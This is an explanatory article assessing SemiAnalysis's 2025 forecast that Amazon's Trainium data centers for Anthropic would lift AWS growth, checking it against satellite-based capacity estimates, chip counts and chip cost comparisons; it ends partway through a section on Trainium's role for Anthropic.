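# SemiAnalysis's 2025 report on Amazon's Trainium data centers for Anthropic, and how its forecast held up

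## What the report claimed and who wrote it

In *Amazon’s AI Resurgence*, published in September 2025, four analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS) would be growing by more than 20% year on year by the end of 2025 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025). AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents computing power and storage to other companies. The analysts tied their forecast to one customer, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Amazon was building very large data centers for Anthropic and filling them with Trainium, its own line of AI chips. The analysts expected Anthropic's payments for this capacity to lift AWS's revenue within about four months. AWS growth passed 20% before the end of the year, but it is much harder to establish from public evidence how much of that growth came from Anthropic's Trainium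 data centers.

Year-on-year growth compares a quarter's revenue with the same quarter a year earlier. AWS was then growing at a rate in the high teens. Even a small rise, to above 20%, mattered because AWS earned about 60% of Amazon's profits and investors expected the opposite. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was adding more new revenue each quarter than AWS, Google's cloud was catching up, and Amazon's shares had performed worst that year among the four large technology companies that the authors compared.

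### SemiAnalysis and its clients

Dylan Patel started SemiAnalysis in 2020 as a one-man venture, according to the company's profile of him, *Dylan Patel*. He is still its chief executive and chief analyst. The firm is best known for its newsletter, where the Amazon report appeared on 3 September 2025. According to Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*, SemiAnalysis expected revenue of more than $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year before, with only a fraction coming from newsletter subscriptions.

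The firm's larger business is selling research and data to institutions, much of it as detailed spreadsheets it calls models. Its catalogue, *Latest across your models*, now lists fourteen, four of which supplied figures for the Amazon report. The Datacenter Industry Model covers the capacity and construction progress of more than 5,000 data centers, and the Accelerator & HBM Model covers shipments of AI chips and their memory. The AI Cloud TCO Model calculates total cost of ownership (TCO), which is what a chip costs over its life, including purchase, power, housing and networking. The Tokenomics Model estimates the revenue and costs of running AI models. The AWS growth forecast came from Core Research, a separate research service for institutions.

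The authors' jobs are divided in much the same way. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros leads the data-center model and, according to SemiAnalysis' *Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros*, used to work in stock investing. Myron Xie leads the chip model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Myron Xie*. AJ Kourabi had written with Patel in June 2025 about reinforcement learning, a way of training AI models by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and Kourabi and Patel (2026) returned to the subject the following January. The Trainium report's authors cited reinforcement learning to explain why Anthropic would want the chips at all.

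The buyers of this research have a financial stake in its contents. *Datacenter Industry Model*, SemiAnalysis' description of the product, lists as clients large investors, major chip companies and hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest clouds. In the Amazon report, SemiAnalysis goes further and says that "all hyperscalers" trust the model, which, taken literally, includes Amazon.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave the forecast to paying Core Research subscribers about a month before they published it. On 4 September, the day after publication, Amazon's shares climbed more than 3%. Investing.com's *Amazon shares rise as report highlights an ’AWS AI resurgence’* (2025) linked the rise to the report. The authors also mentioned that a Trainium supplier they had pointed out to clients two months earlier had since gone up 73%. There is nothing irregular in selling research before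 giving some of it away, but the public text was partly an advertisement for the paid products and invited readers to get in touch for the underlying data. Most of its figures come from those products, so a reader without a subscription cannot check them at the source.

The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* describes Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. The profile also includes evidence of his independence. Days after the chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, praised SemiAnalysis on stage, Patel published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's next chips. SemiAnalysis later called its Amazon forecast a "blockbuster call" in a report on the next Trainium generation.

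This account is based on the public part of the Amazon report, because only paying subscribers can read the last part. That part covers Anthropic's prospects, Amazon's AI business apart from Anthropic, and Trainium volumes in 2026 and 2027. It may also contain some of the authors' strongest reservations, since they promised to explain at the end why "everything isn't rosy".

### Amazon, Anthropic and the "cloud crisis"

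The 2025 forecast reversed an earlier warning from the same firm. In *Amazon's Cloud Crisis*, Patel (2023) thought that Amazon's culture, business choices and custom hardware could leave it behind in the next era of computing, which AI would shape. AWS had launched a storage service in 2006 and a computing service soon after, and had become the largest cloud business. Patel still attributed part of its lead to hardware that Amazon designed for itself. The main example was Nitro, a chip that takes over security, networking and management tasks from a server's main processor, leaving more of that processor to rent out. Patel estimated the saving at more than $7 billion a year.

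The technical half of that argument was available only to subscribers, but Patel (2023) restated it in *Amazon Anthropic* in October 2023. Patel wrote that Amazon's in-house hardware, including Nitro and the first Trainium chips, was poorly suited to large language models, and that Nvidia was allocating Amazon fewer chips than Amazon's share of the cloud market would suggest. He also argued that the databases that kept ordinary customers on AWS did little to keep AI companies there, because storing and moving data costs them little compared with computing, so they can easily use several clouds.

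Patel wrote the October piece a week after Amazon made its first deal with Anthropic, a company founded by former leaders of OpenAI. Amazon invested $1.25 billion through a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares, with an option to raise its investment to $4 billion. In return, Anthropic made AWS its primary cloud provider. Built In's *Amazon Invests Up to $4B in OpenAI Rival Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic also agreed to use Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. The 2025 report dates the chip commitment to March 2024, when Amazon completed the first $4 billion, according to Thurrott's *Amazon Expands Partnership with Anthropic*. AWS customers could use Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models.

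In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which said the deal brought Amazon's total to $8 billion and left it a minority investor. AWS also became Anthropic's primary partner for training, or building models, as distinct from inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. By then Anthropic's engineers were working with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium, on future generations of the chip.

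In such a deal, the customer may spend Amazon's investment on AWS, returning the money to Amazon. In October 2023 Patel guessed that Amazon was paying mostly in cloud credits rather than dollars, though he noted that others disagreed.

### Why AWS lagged in AI

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues began by dividing the buyers of AI computing into two groups, each of which posed a different problem for AWS. Startups, research institutes and companies running pilot projects rent modest clusters and want the cloud provider to manage the software. A few giant customers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent bare machines in enormous numbers.

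The report attributed AWS's trouble with smaller customers to its network. Training a large model requires many chips to constantly exchange partial results, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. Most clouds use Nvidia's networking products or equipment from suppliers such as Cisco and Arista that follows a common standard, but AWS uses its own system, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). The authors judged EFA slower and less pleasant to use than these rivals, though they granted that the newest version was improving. EFA also delayed new products, because Amazon had to adapt each Nvidia system to its own network before offering it. The authors based their judgment on ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's own rating of AI clouds, and the public text includes no speed measurements.

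The authors gave more weight to AWS's lack of an anchor customer, a single buyer large enough to justify building a data center or a chip line. Microsoft had one in OpenAI, which ran its software in Microsoft's data centers after Microsoft made an investment that Fortune's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023) put at $13 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that by mid-2025 OpenAI was spending more than $10 billion on cloud computing, all of it with Azure. The authors attributed Azure's lead in AI entirely to this relationship. That is a strong claim, but so much spending by one customer would noticeably raise the growth rate of any cloud business.

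Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $5 billion during 2025, but AWS had benefited little from that growth. The authors gave two reasons, both of which are also caveats to their own thesis. First, Anthropic spent less than half as much on cloud services as OpenAI in the second quarter of 2025. Second, a large share of that spending went to Google, which had invested $300 million in Anthropic in late 2022 and which, the authors believed, served most of Anthropic's inference on its own TPU chips. AWS had been Anthropic's "primary cloud provider" since September 2023, yet the authors described Google as Anthropic's preferred cloud partner in 2023 and 2024, so the title was evidently a poor guide to where Anthropic spent its money.

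These caveats support the forecast in one way and weaken it in another. If Anthropic had so far paid AWS little, new data centers could add a lot of revenue from a low base. But Anthropic had already shown that it would take its business elsewhere, and SemiAnalysis expected its use of Google's chips to grow hugely in 2026.

### From buildings to revenue

Most of the new capacity was at three AWS campuses in the final stages of construction, with a combined IT power of more than 1.3 gigawatts (GW). IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other overhead. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. The campuses were to use Trainium2, the generation of chip then in production, which the authors considered well behind Nvidia's best but good value for Anthropic's purposes. They expected just under a million of these chips at the largest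 campus, in New Carlisle, Indiana. It belongs to Project Rainier, Amazon's name for its Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic. Nine months earlier, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*, had described Rainier as a cluster of 400,000 chips.

The route from these buildings to the growth forecast has four steps:

1. Amazon finishes the three campuses.
2. Amazon installs working Trainium2 chips in them.
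3. Anthropic uses the chips, and AWS bills it.
4. The bills are large enough, next to everything else AWS sells, to carry its growth above 20%.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Satellite images bear directly on the first step. For the second, SemiAnalysis had supply-chain data indicating that chip production had surged since the start of the year, but finished server racks lag behind chips. Trainium had also run into yield problems in assembly, meaning that too many units came out faulty. SemiAnalysis called these problems normal for a new system and mentioned them alongside its view that the campuses looked complete from above but earned almost nothing.

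The third step depends on a private contract. The authors could cite Anthropic's fast-growing revenue and its new funding round of about $13 billion as evidence that it could pay, but not as evidence of how much it had agreed to pay or from what date. The fourth step is a calculation from SemiAnalysis's paid research, and outsiders can't redo it from the public text because that text gives neither a price per chip nor a quarterly bill.

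Growth above 20% also wouldn't prove that the first three steps had happened. AWS has many other customers, and Anthropic can also add to its growth when companies buy Claude through Bedrock. A test of the report therefore has to check the steps as well as the result.

Some of the wording makes the forecast harder to check. The authors expected the campuses to contribute "meaningfully" to revenue by the end of 2025 but didn't say how much revenue that meant. They wrote that the three campuses were solely for Anthropic's training, but just before that they wrote that AWS was building partly to win some of Anthropic's inference from Google. The growth figure is the easiest claim to check because Amazon publishes AWS revenue every quarter.

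| Claim of September 2025 | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Three campuses in the final stages of construction have over 1.3 GW of IT power | Satellite images, permits, power records |
| The largest campus will hold just under a million Trainium2 chips | Amazon's statements, chip shipments |
| The capacity at the three campuses is solely for Anthropic's training | Statements by Amazon and Anthropic |
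| The campuses bring in little revenue so far | Dates on which the chips went into use |
| They contribute meaningfully to AWS revenue by the end of 2025 | Amazon's accounts, estimates of Anthropic's spending |
| AWS grows by more than 20% year on year by the end of 2025 | Amazon's quarterly accounts |

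## What satellite images showed about the campuses

SemiAnalysis was broadly right about the buildings. In September 2025, Amazon was close to finishing data centers with roughly 1.3 GW of IT power, and the largest campus, New Carlisle, was on its way to holding about a million chips. Only about 0.9 GW was probably ready by December 2025, though, and New Carlisle probably didn't reach a million chips until about March 2026.

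The main evidence is Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a timeline of the campus, and its records for other Amazon sites. Epoch AI is a research organization that publishes data on AI, including estimates of the power and computing capacity of large data centers. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but its data-center model is private, so the method described here is Epoch AI's and may differ.

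### How to estimate power from above

A data center takes a year or more to build, and most of the stages are visible from space: cleared land, foundations, walls and a roof. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, so analysts can tell to within weeks when land was cleared and a roof was completed. Identifying equipment outside the building requires sharper commercial images. Backup generators appear as thin rectangles in rows beside the building. Cooling units are also rectangular but have fans on top. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

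The next step is to estimate how much power the computers in each building can draw. Almost all the electricity they use turns into heat, so the estimate can be based on the building's cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers, the usual calculation multiplies the number of cooling units by the capacity of each, then subtracts the heat from other equipment.

This calculation doesn't work for most of Amazon's buildings. The standard AWS design cools its computers with outside air and has no obvious external fans, so Epoch AI leaves it out of the cooling model. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described the same design and considered it identical to that of ordinary AWS data centers from five years earlier.

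Diesel generators pollute the air when they run, so a data center normally needs an air permit, and the application gives the number and size of its generators. Companies often install enough of them to run the whole site at its peak, so the application can help to estimate the site's peak power use. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI used the permit application for the northern part of the campus, the specifications of the generator model it lists, Amazon's announcement that the campus had opened, and a later permit for its expansion.

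Generators have to power cooling and lighting as well as computers. Epoch AI assumes by default that an Amazon data center needs 1.2 watts in total for every watt of IT power. Its totals come to about 57 MW of IT power for each of the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle and each finished building in Mississippi, which suggests that it worked out a figure for one standard building and multiplied it by the number of buildings. Cleanview, another tracker, lists one of the Mississippi buildings at 69 MW, almost exactly 57 MW plus the extra 20%.

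A finished site can differ from its permits. Parrott (2026), in *Amazon data center violates air permits in multiple ways*, reported that Amazon had installed two 1,600-kilowatt generators at New Carlisle where the state had approved 1,500-kilowatt ones. Three months later, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) announced that Amazon wanted to add two generators and modify others. These changes are tiny for a campus this large. A bigger problem is that some companies install much less backup power than their sites use. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it estimates at 1,037 MW, that range is about 740 to 1,450 MW.

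Epoch AI's power estimates are a largely independent check on SemiAnalysis's because they share little data. SemiAnalysis isn't among Epoch AI's four sources for New Carlisle, and Epoch AI's general method cites it only in a footnote about the energy overhead of a different type of data center. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first campus anywhere to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Still, both look at the same roofs and probably the same permits, so a misleading permit could skew both estimates. Epoch AI's separate estimates of chip sales are a weaker check because they use SemiAnalysis's figures.

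### New Carlisle and Canton

Amazon began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024. By 23 June 2025, Epoch AI counted buildings 1–7 as operational, with 398 MW of IT power, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months.

An image from 26 September 2025, three weeks after SemiAnalysis published its report, best shows what "final stages of construction" meant. Building 16 had its roof, contractors were installing generators for buildings 8–15, and buildings 17 and 18 were still under construction. Sixteen buildings were therefore complete or nearly complete, enough for about 910 MW.

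The buildings came into use in stages. Epoch AI counted buildings 8–11 as operational by 23 December, when their generators looked complete and their roofs had been on for more than seven months. That brought its total for the campus to 626 MW. In February 2026, a few generators at buildings 12–16 still looked unfinished. Epoch AI added these buildings in March, for a total of 910 MW, assuming they would take as long as the earlier ones.

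The figure of 1,037 MW for October 2026 is even less certain. The latest satellite image in the record, from 3 June, shows roofs on buildings 17 and 18 but crews still working on the equipment around them. Epoch AI estimated the October date by adding its usual five months to the probable date of the roofs, then four more for the unfinished equipment.

The second site is near Canton, Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* puts it at 284 MW from June 2025, based on five buildings that had been roofed for five months and equipped with generators since April. An October image confirmed that all five had their cooling and backup power. By June 2026 Amazon had put roofs on two more, but Epoch AI didn't yet count them as operational.

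Together the two sites had 682 MW in June 2025, 910 MW in December, 1,194 MW in March 2026 and 1,321 MW in October 2026. On these numbers, the two sites passed 1.3 GW about 13 months after the report, but SemiAnalysis's 1.3 GW figure covered three campuses.

### The third campus

The text of the September 2025 report doesn't name the three campuses. The best candidate for the third is Ridgeland, Mississippi. According to Baxtel, a data-center directory, Amazon's $10 billion project in the state has one campus near Canton and another in Ridgeland. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* describes the site as a likely part of Project Rainier. SemiAnalysis's later work also supports this identification. In *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote that AWS had quickly built close to 2 GW "in Indiana and Mississippi",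 and illustrated the point with maps of the data centers where Anthropic trains its models.

Amazon's campus in Salem Township, Pennsylvania, is another candidate besides Ridgeland. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cited a person familiar with the matter who placed Rainier in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. But the state approved 48 large generators at Salem Township only in January 2026, so the buildings they serve were probably not close to completion in September 2025 (PA Environment Daily, *DEP Approves Air Quality Permit For Installation Of 53 Emergency Power Generators*, 2026). The notice also doesn't mention Rainier. Rainier may include a Pennsylvania site that isn't one of SemiAnalysis's three campuses, and Ridgeland remains likely but unconfirmed.

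The table covers Ridgeland as well as the other two sites. All figures are Epoch AI's estimates of operational IT power in megawatts, and the totals are simple sums.

| Date | New Carlisle | Canton | Canton and New Carlisle | Ridgeland | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 398 | 284 | 682 | – | 682 |
| December 2025 | 626 | 284 | 910 | – | 910 |
| March 2026 | 910 | 284 | 1,194 | – | 1,194 |
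| May 2026 | 910 | 284 | 1,194 | 228 | 1,422 |
| October 2026 | 1,037 | 284 | 1,321 | 228 | 1,549 |

With Ridgeland included, the total passed 1.3 GW by May 2026, and possibly a little earlier, because Epoch AI has no entry for Ridgeland between October 2025, when one building had a finished roof, and May, when four looked complete.

SemiAnalysis wrote that over 1.3 GW was nearing completion. By the same figures, sixteen buildings at New Carlisle, five at Canton and the first four at Ridgeland total 1.42 GW. Some of the Ridgeland buildings may have been too far from completion to count in September 2025, and without Ridgeland the total is 1.19 GW. Either way, SemiAnalysis's figure is well within Epoch AI's margin of error. The revenue forecast depends more on when the capacity came online, and by the end of 2025 only about 70% of the 1.3 GW was operational.

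### Did New Carlisle hold a million chips?

SemiAnalysis expected just under a million Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle alone but didn't say by when. Most public statements about a million chips refer to more than that one campus.

In an October 2025 interview, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that Anthropic was already running about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana. Epoch AI matches these chips to buildings 1–7. When Amazon announced later that month that Project Rainier was in use, it gave nearly the same number for the whole project, which it described as "spread across multiple data centers". It expected Claude to be on more than a million Trainium2 chips across all locations by the end of the year.

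Some press reports applied the million-chip figure to the Indiana campus alone. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reported that AWS planned to double the 500,000 chips at the site by the end of 2025, and Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* also listed a million as the site's year-end figure. Amazon's announcement doesn't support this. It is also inconsistent about when Claude would reach a million chips, since according to its opening summary Claude is on them "now".

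Albergotti also understood that Claude was already running on a million chips. Ron Diamant, an Amazon engineer, put Rainier at roughly a gigawatt and 1,300 exaflops, or 1,300 billion billion calculations per second. A Trainium2 chip has about two-thirds of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, so 1,300 exaflops would take about a million chips. But Diamant's figure was the potential of the whole project, across several states.

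Later statements leave the question open because none gives a chip count for New Carlisle after October 2025. In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed" in total, but still described Project Rainier as having more than 500,000. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the project's number would keep rising, according to MarketBeat. Anthropic said in April, when it agreed to buy much more capacity from Amazon, that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips.

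The alternative is to work from the buildings. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales counts one H100-equivalent as about 1.5 Trainium2 chips. The record for New Carlisle then converts as follows:

- June 2025: 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about 450,000 Trainium2 chips
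- December 2025: 471,000, or about 710,000 chips
- March 2026: 686,000, or about 1.03 million chips
- October 2026: 818,000, or about 1.23 million chips

The first figure agrees with Garman's, but Amazon's announcement is one of Epoch AI's sources, so this isn't independent confirmation. The third figure, which covers the 16 buildings that had roofs in September 2025, is more informative, and it comes very close to SemiAnalysis's estimate for the campus. By this estimate, New Carlisle reached a million chips when buildings 12–16 opened, around March 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 500,000 to 1 million chips for the end of 2025, so the campus could have reached a million by then, but that is the very top of the range.

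The true date could also be later, because the estimate assumes that a finished building is full. In January 2026, Epoch AI used the Rainier sites to estimate that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in total. Amazon's disclosure the next month showed 1.4 million, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction. Much of the error may have come from Epoch AI's assumptions about how many chips were at other sites. But its figures for New Carlisle and Canton alone imply about 1.35 million chips by March 2026, nearly as many as Amazon had received for all purposes by early February. Amazon was still adding Trainium2 chips that spring, but it also needed some for other AWS customers. The simplest explanation is that some of the finished buildings were still partly empty.

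### Tenants, chips and revenue

Satellite images of Amazon's campuses make it easy to date the roofs, but they don't show which buildings are for Anthropic, because AWS uses the same design for its ordinary cloud business. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or the power they use. The Federation accepts that images can't show the chips but considers the images good evidence of construction progress and broad capacity.

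For that reason Epoch AI marks Anthropic's use of Canton and Ridgeland as "speculative". New Carlisle is the only campus where Amazon has confirmed the use of Trainium2 chips. If another customer occupied the Mississippi sites, SemiAnalysis's 1.3 GW would still be right as a measure of the buildings' capacity, but much of its argument about Anthropic would fail.

Satellite images are weakest as evidence of revenue. Epoch AI considers 12 buildings at New Carlisle and Canton, with 682 MW, to have been operational since June 2025, but in September SemiAnalysis thought the campuses were earning hardly anything. The two views may be compatible, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* defines operational capacity as power that a facility can already draw, whether or not anyone is using it. A building may have electricity but lack working racks, and SemiAnalysis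 had reported faults in rack assembly.

The June date may also be too early. It is based on a gap of about five months between a finished roof and a working building, but Epoch AI waited more than seven months before counting buildings 8–11 and now allows nine for the next buildings at Canton. With those longer gaps, the first seven buildings at New Carlisle would have opened between about August and October 2025, which fits SemiAnalysis's remark much better. DataCenterNews says seven buildings were running within seven months of the start of construction in September 2024, or by about April 2025. The only firm evidence is Garman's statement that the chips were running in October, although Amazon's reported jump in Trainium2 revenue during the third quarter suggests that some were in paid use before then.

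### Expansion plans

SemiAnalysis also wrote in September 2025 that AWS was breaking ground on more gigawatt-scale data centers. At New Carlisle, the outlines of a site for buildings 19–32 were visible by February 2026. An air permit filed in May 2026 suggests that the whole campus will eventually need 2.3 GW, including cooling and other overhead, slightly more than the 2.2 GW reported when it opened. Epoch AI converts this to 1,925 MW of IT power and expects Amazon to fill the new buildings with Trainium3, the next generation of the chip.

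Epoch AI's completion date of March 2028 is doubtful. It allows 22 months from May 2026, when the foundations of several buildings were visible, according to one entry in the record. According to another entry, the same land was bare on 3 June. If the second entry is correct, the buildings will probably open later than March 2028.

Amazon plans to develop more land nearby. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Public Notice* (2026), also from May, covers a water-quality application for a data-center campus in New Carlisle. Building the campus would fill almost five acres of wetland. Amazon first applied in January 2025 and changed the project after a public hearing. It is unclear from the notice whether the campus includes buildings 19–32. In Mississippi, Epoch AI projects 683 MW at Canton and 840 MW at Ridgeland by 2028.

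By power, New Carlisle was already the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, with 946 MW. Epoch AI ranks it third by computing capacity, behind Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which both deliver more computing from less electricity.

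## Why Anthropic would choose a slower chip

Trainium2 is much slower than the Nvidia chips that Anthropic could have rented instead. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues compared it with GB200, Nvidia's leading product at the time. A Trainium2 chip can do 667 trillion calculations per second (TFLOP/s) in a 16-bit number format common in training, while a GB200 chip can do 2,500 trillion. The report gives Nvidia's advantage as 3.85 times, but 2,500 divided by 667 is about 3.75.

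The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors, than in arithmetic. Trainium2 moves 2,900 gigabytes per second and GB200 moves 8,000, about 2.8 times as much. SemiAnalysis based its case for Trainium2 on this difference, arguing that Anthropic needed bandwidth more than arithmetic for its plans and that Amazon's chip supplied bandwidth more cheaply.

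### How memory limits a language model

*AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) explains that a language model works in two stages. The model first reads the whole prompt. The chip can load the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and apply them to every word together, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token.

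A rough calculation shows how much the second stage depends on memory speed. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, and applying it to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Writing a single answer therefore needs about one operation per byte. In December 2024 Patel and colleagues calculated that Trainium2 can do about 226 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with 300 to 560 for Nvidia's GB200, its older H100 and one of Google's TPUs. When writing a single answer, any of these chips would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle, and the one with the fastest memory would finish first.

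Operators reduce this waste by writing many answers at once, so that the chip can read the weights once and use them for every answer. By the same simple estimate, Trainium2 would need to write about 226 answers at once before its arithmetic became the limit. In practice it often needs more, because each answer has its own stored context, which the chip must read separately. Many recent models also send each token through only a few parts of the network, so each weight is used for fewer of the answers. Patel and colleagues cited this trend in model design as a reason Amazon may have been right to build a chip with relatively little computing power for its memory bandwidth.

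In reinforcement learning, the model generates a lot of text because it makes many attempts, called rollouts, at each task. Generating rollouts depends on bandwidth just as answering users does, but updating the weights afterward is mostly arithmetic. The balance between bandwidth and arithmetic depends on how long the rollouts are and how many the operator runs together.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues asserted that bandwidth was the tighter limit on Anthropic's plans, but they gave no data on its workloads. Later reporting supports the general idea. Chen and Patel (2026) write in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic runs its rollouts on Trainium2 and Trainium3, but they don't say what share of its computing this takes up.

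### What Trainium2 has to cost

Trainium2 has about 36% of GB200's bandwidth, so it is cheaper per unit of bandwidth only if its TCO per chip is below about 36% of GB200's. It has about 27% of GB200's arithmetic throughput, so it is cheaper per unit of arithmetic only if its TCO per chip is below about 27% of GB200's. The table sets GB200's TCO per chip at 100 and tries three values for Trainium2.

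| Chip | TCO per chip | Cost per 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth | Cost per 100 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 100 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| Trainium2 at 25% | 25 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Trainium2 at 30% | 30 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Trainium2 at 40% | 40 | 13.8 | 6.0 |

The 30% row matches SemiAnalysis's finding that Nvidia was well ahead on the cost of training arithmetic, while Trainium2 was strong on the cost of bandwidth and of generating tokens. If that finding is correct, the true ratio was probably between 27% and 36%. The TCO figures are proprietary, so outsiders can't check them. In most places SemiAnalysis claims an "advantage" for Trainium2 in bandwidth per TCO, but in one it calls the chip only "highly competitive", which could mean a near tie.

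The thresholds use peak speeds, which real software doesn't reach. SemiAnalysis adjusted its arithmetic figures for this but didn't publish how. TCO also measures what the chip costs its owner, Amazon, so Anthropic benefits only if Amazon passes the saving on in the rent. Amazon's Andy Jassy said that Trainium2 gave customers 30% to 40% better value than other options, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*, but he didn't name a rival or workload.

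### The same test for Trainium3

Amazon launched Trainium3, the successor to Trainium2, in December 2025. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) reported in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that it has 144 gigabytes of memory, up from Trainium2's 96, and 4,900 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, a 70% increase. Part of the bandwidth gain came from replacing Samsung's memory with faster products from Hynix and Micron. Amazon doubled the chip's speed in an 8-bit format but left its 16-bit speed unchanged, so Trainium3 has an even higher ratio of memory bandwidth to 16-bit speed than Trainium2.

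A SemiAnalysis benchmark put the total cost of Trainium3 at $1.05 per chip-hour and that of Nvidia's GB300 at $2.31, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). GB300 has the same bandwidth as GB200 and about the same 16-bit speed, so Trainium3 has 61% of GB300's bandwidth and 27% of its 16-bit speed, at 45% of the cost. Trainium3 therefore provides more bandwidth per dollar but less 16-bit arithmetic, and the 2025 argument holds for the newer chip, at least on SemiAnalysis's own costs.

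It doesn't settle the question for Trainium2. If GB200 had also cost $2.31 an hour, Trainium2 would have needed to cost less than about 84 cents an hour, a fifth less than Trainium3. That is plausible for an older chip with less memory. But GB200 was probably cheaper than GB300, in which case Trainium2 would have needed to cost even less.

The benchmark, reported in *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), also measured performance by replaying real sessions of AI coding agents on each system. Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than every other chip except Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. EconoTimes reported that Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much per dollar as GB300. GB300 costs 2.2 times as much per hour, which accounts for almost all of that lead and implies that the two chips produced nearly the same output. Neither the bandwidth nor the arithmetic figures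 would predict such a close result. The paper credits part of Trainium3's performance to a design that can use its full bandwidth even when moving small pieces of data.

Trainium3 was slower to start answering, at 4.5 seconds against 1.8 at the 90th percentile. The test covered one model and one setup, and Amazon's engineers helped SemiAnalysis validate its experiments.

In its 2025 report, SemiAnalysis didn't expect Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation to change the comparison with Trainium3, but it did change the comparison on the cost of running coding agents. AWS now rents out Vera Rubin systems and plans to install 2 million more Nvidia chips within two years, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon expects its next chip, Trainium4, in the second half of 2027, with five times Trainium3's bandwidth and ten times its 4-bit arithmetic throughput.

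Amazon's Trainium3SR, announced on 1 December 2026, shows how much fast memory matters when a model writes its response. Trainium3 reads the prompt, and a second chip with very fast built-in memory writes the response. Dotson reported that Amazon's Ergo model writes 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the extra chip.

### Could Amazon deliver the chips?

A low cost per chip mattered little unless Amazon could get enough working systems. The surge SemiAnalysis saw in its supply-chain data included shipments of finished racks as well as chips, but SemiAnalysis published no quantities. Amazon later reported a count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by February 2026, which supports the claim of high volume.

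SemiAnalysis also didn't give a failure rate for the assembly problems that it considered normal. The rate could matter a lot, because the main version of Trainium2 links 64 chips into one unit, and Patel and colleagues explained in 2024 that a single failed chip puts all 64 out of use. If a random 1% of chips were faulty, nearly half of the units would be out of use until technicians replaced the faulty chips. Faults on that scale would help explain why buildings that looked finished earned so little, but no one has published the actual rate.

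Patel, Nishball and Chu also wrote that Marvell, the outside firm that designed Trainium2, took far too long and struggled with the layer that connects the processors to the memory. Another firm, Alchip, had to help, and Amazon then chose Alchip over Marvell for Trainium3. Patel, Nishball and Chu didn't link these problems to the assembly faults.

### Was Trainium becoming Anthropic's own chip?

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also gave a reason besides cost. They wrote that Trainium2 was becoming a custom chip program for Anthropic, which was heavily involved in every design decision and would soon use more of the chips than Amazon's own services did.

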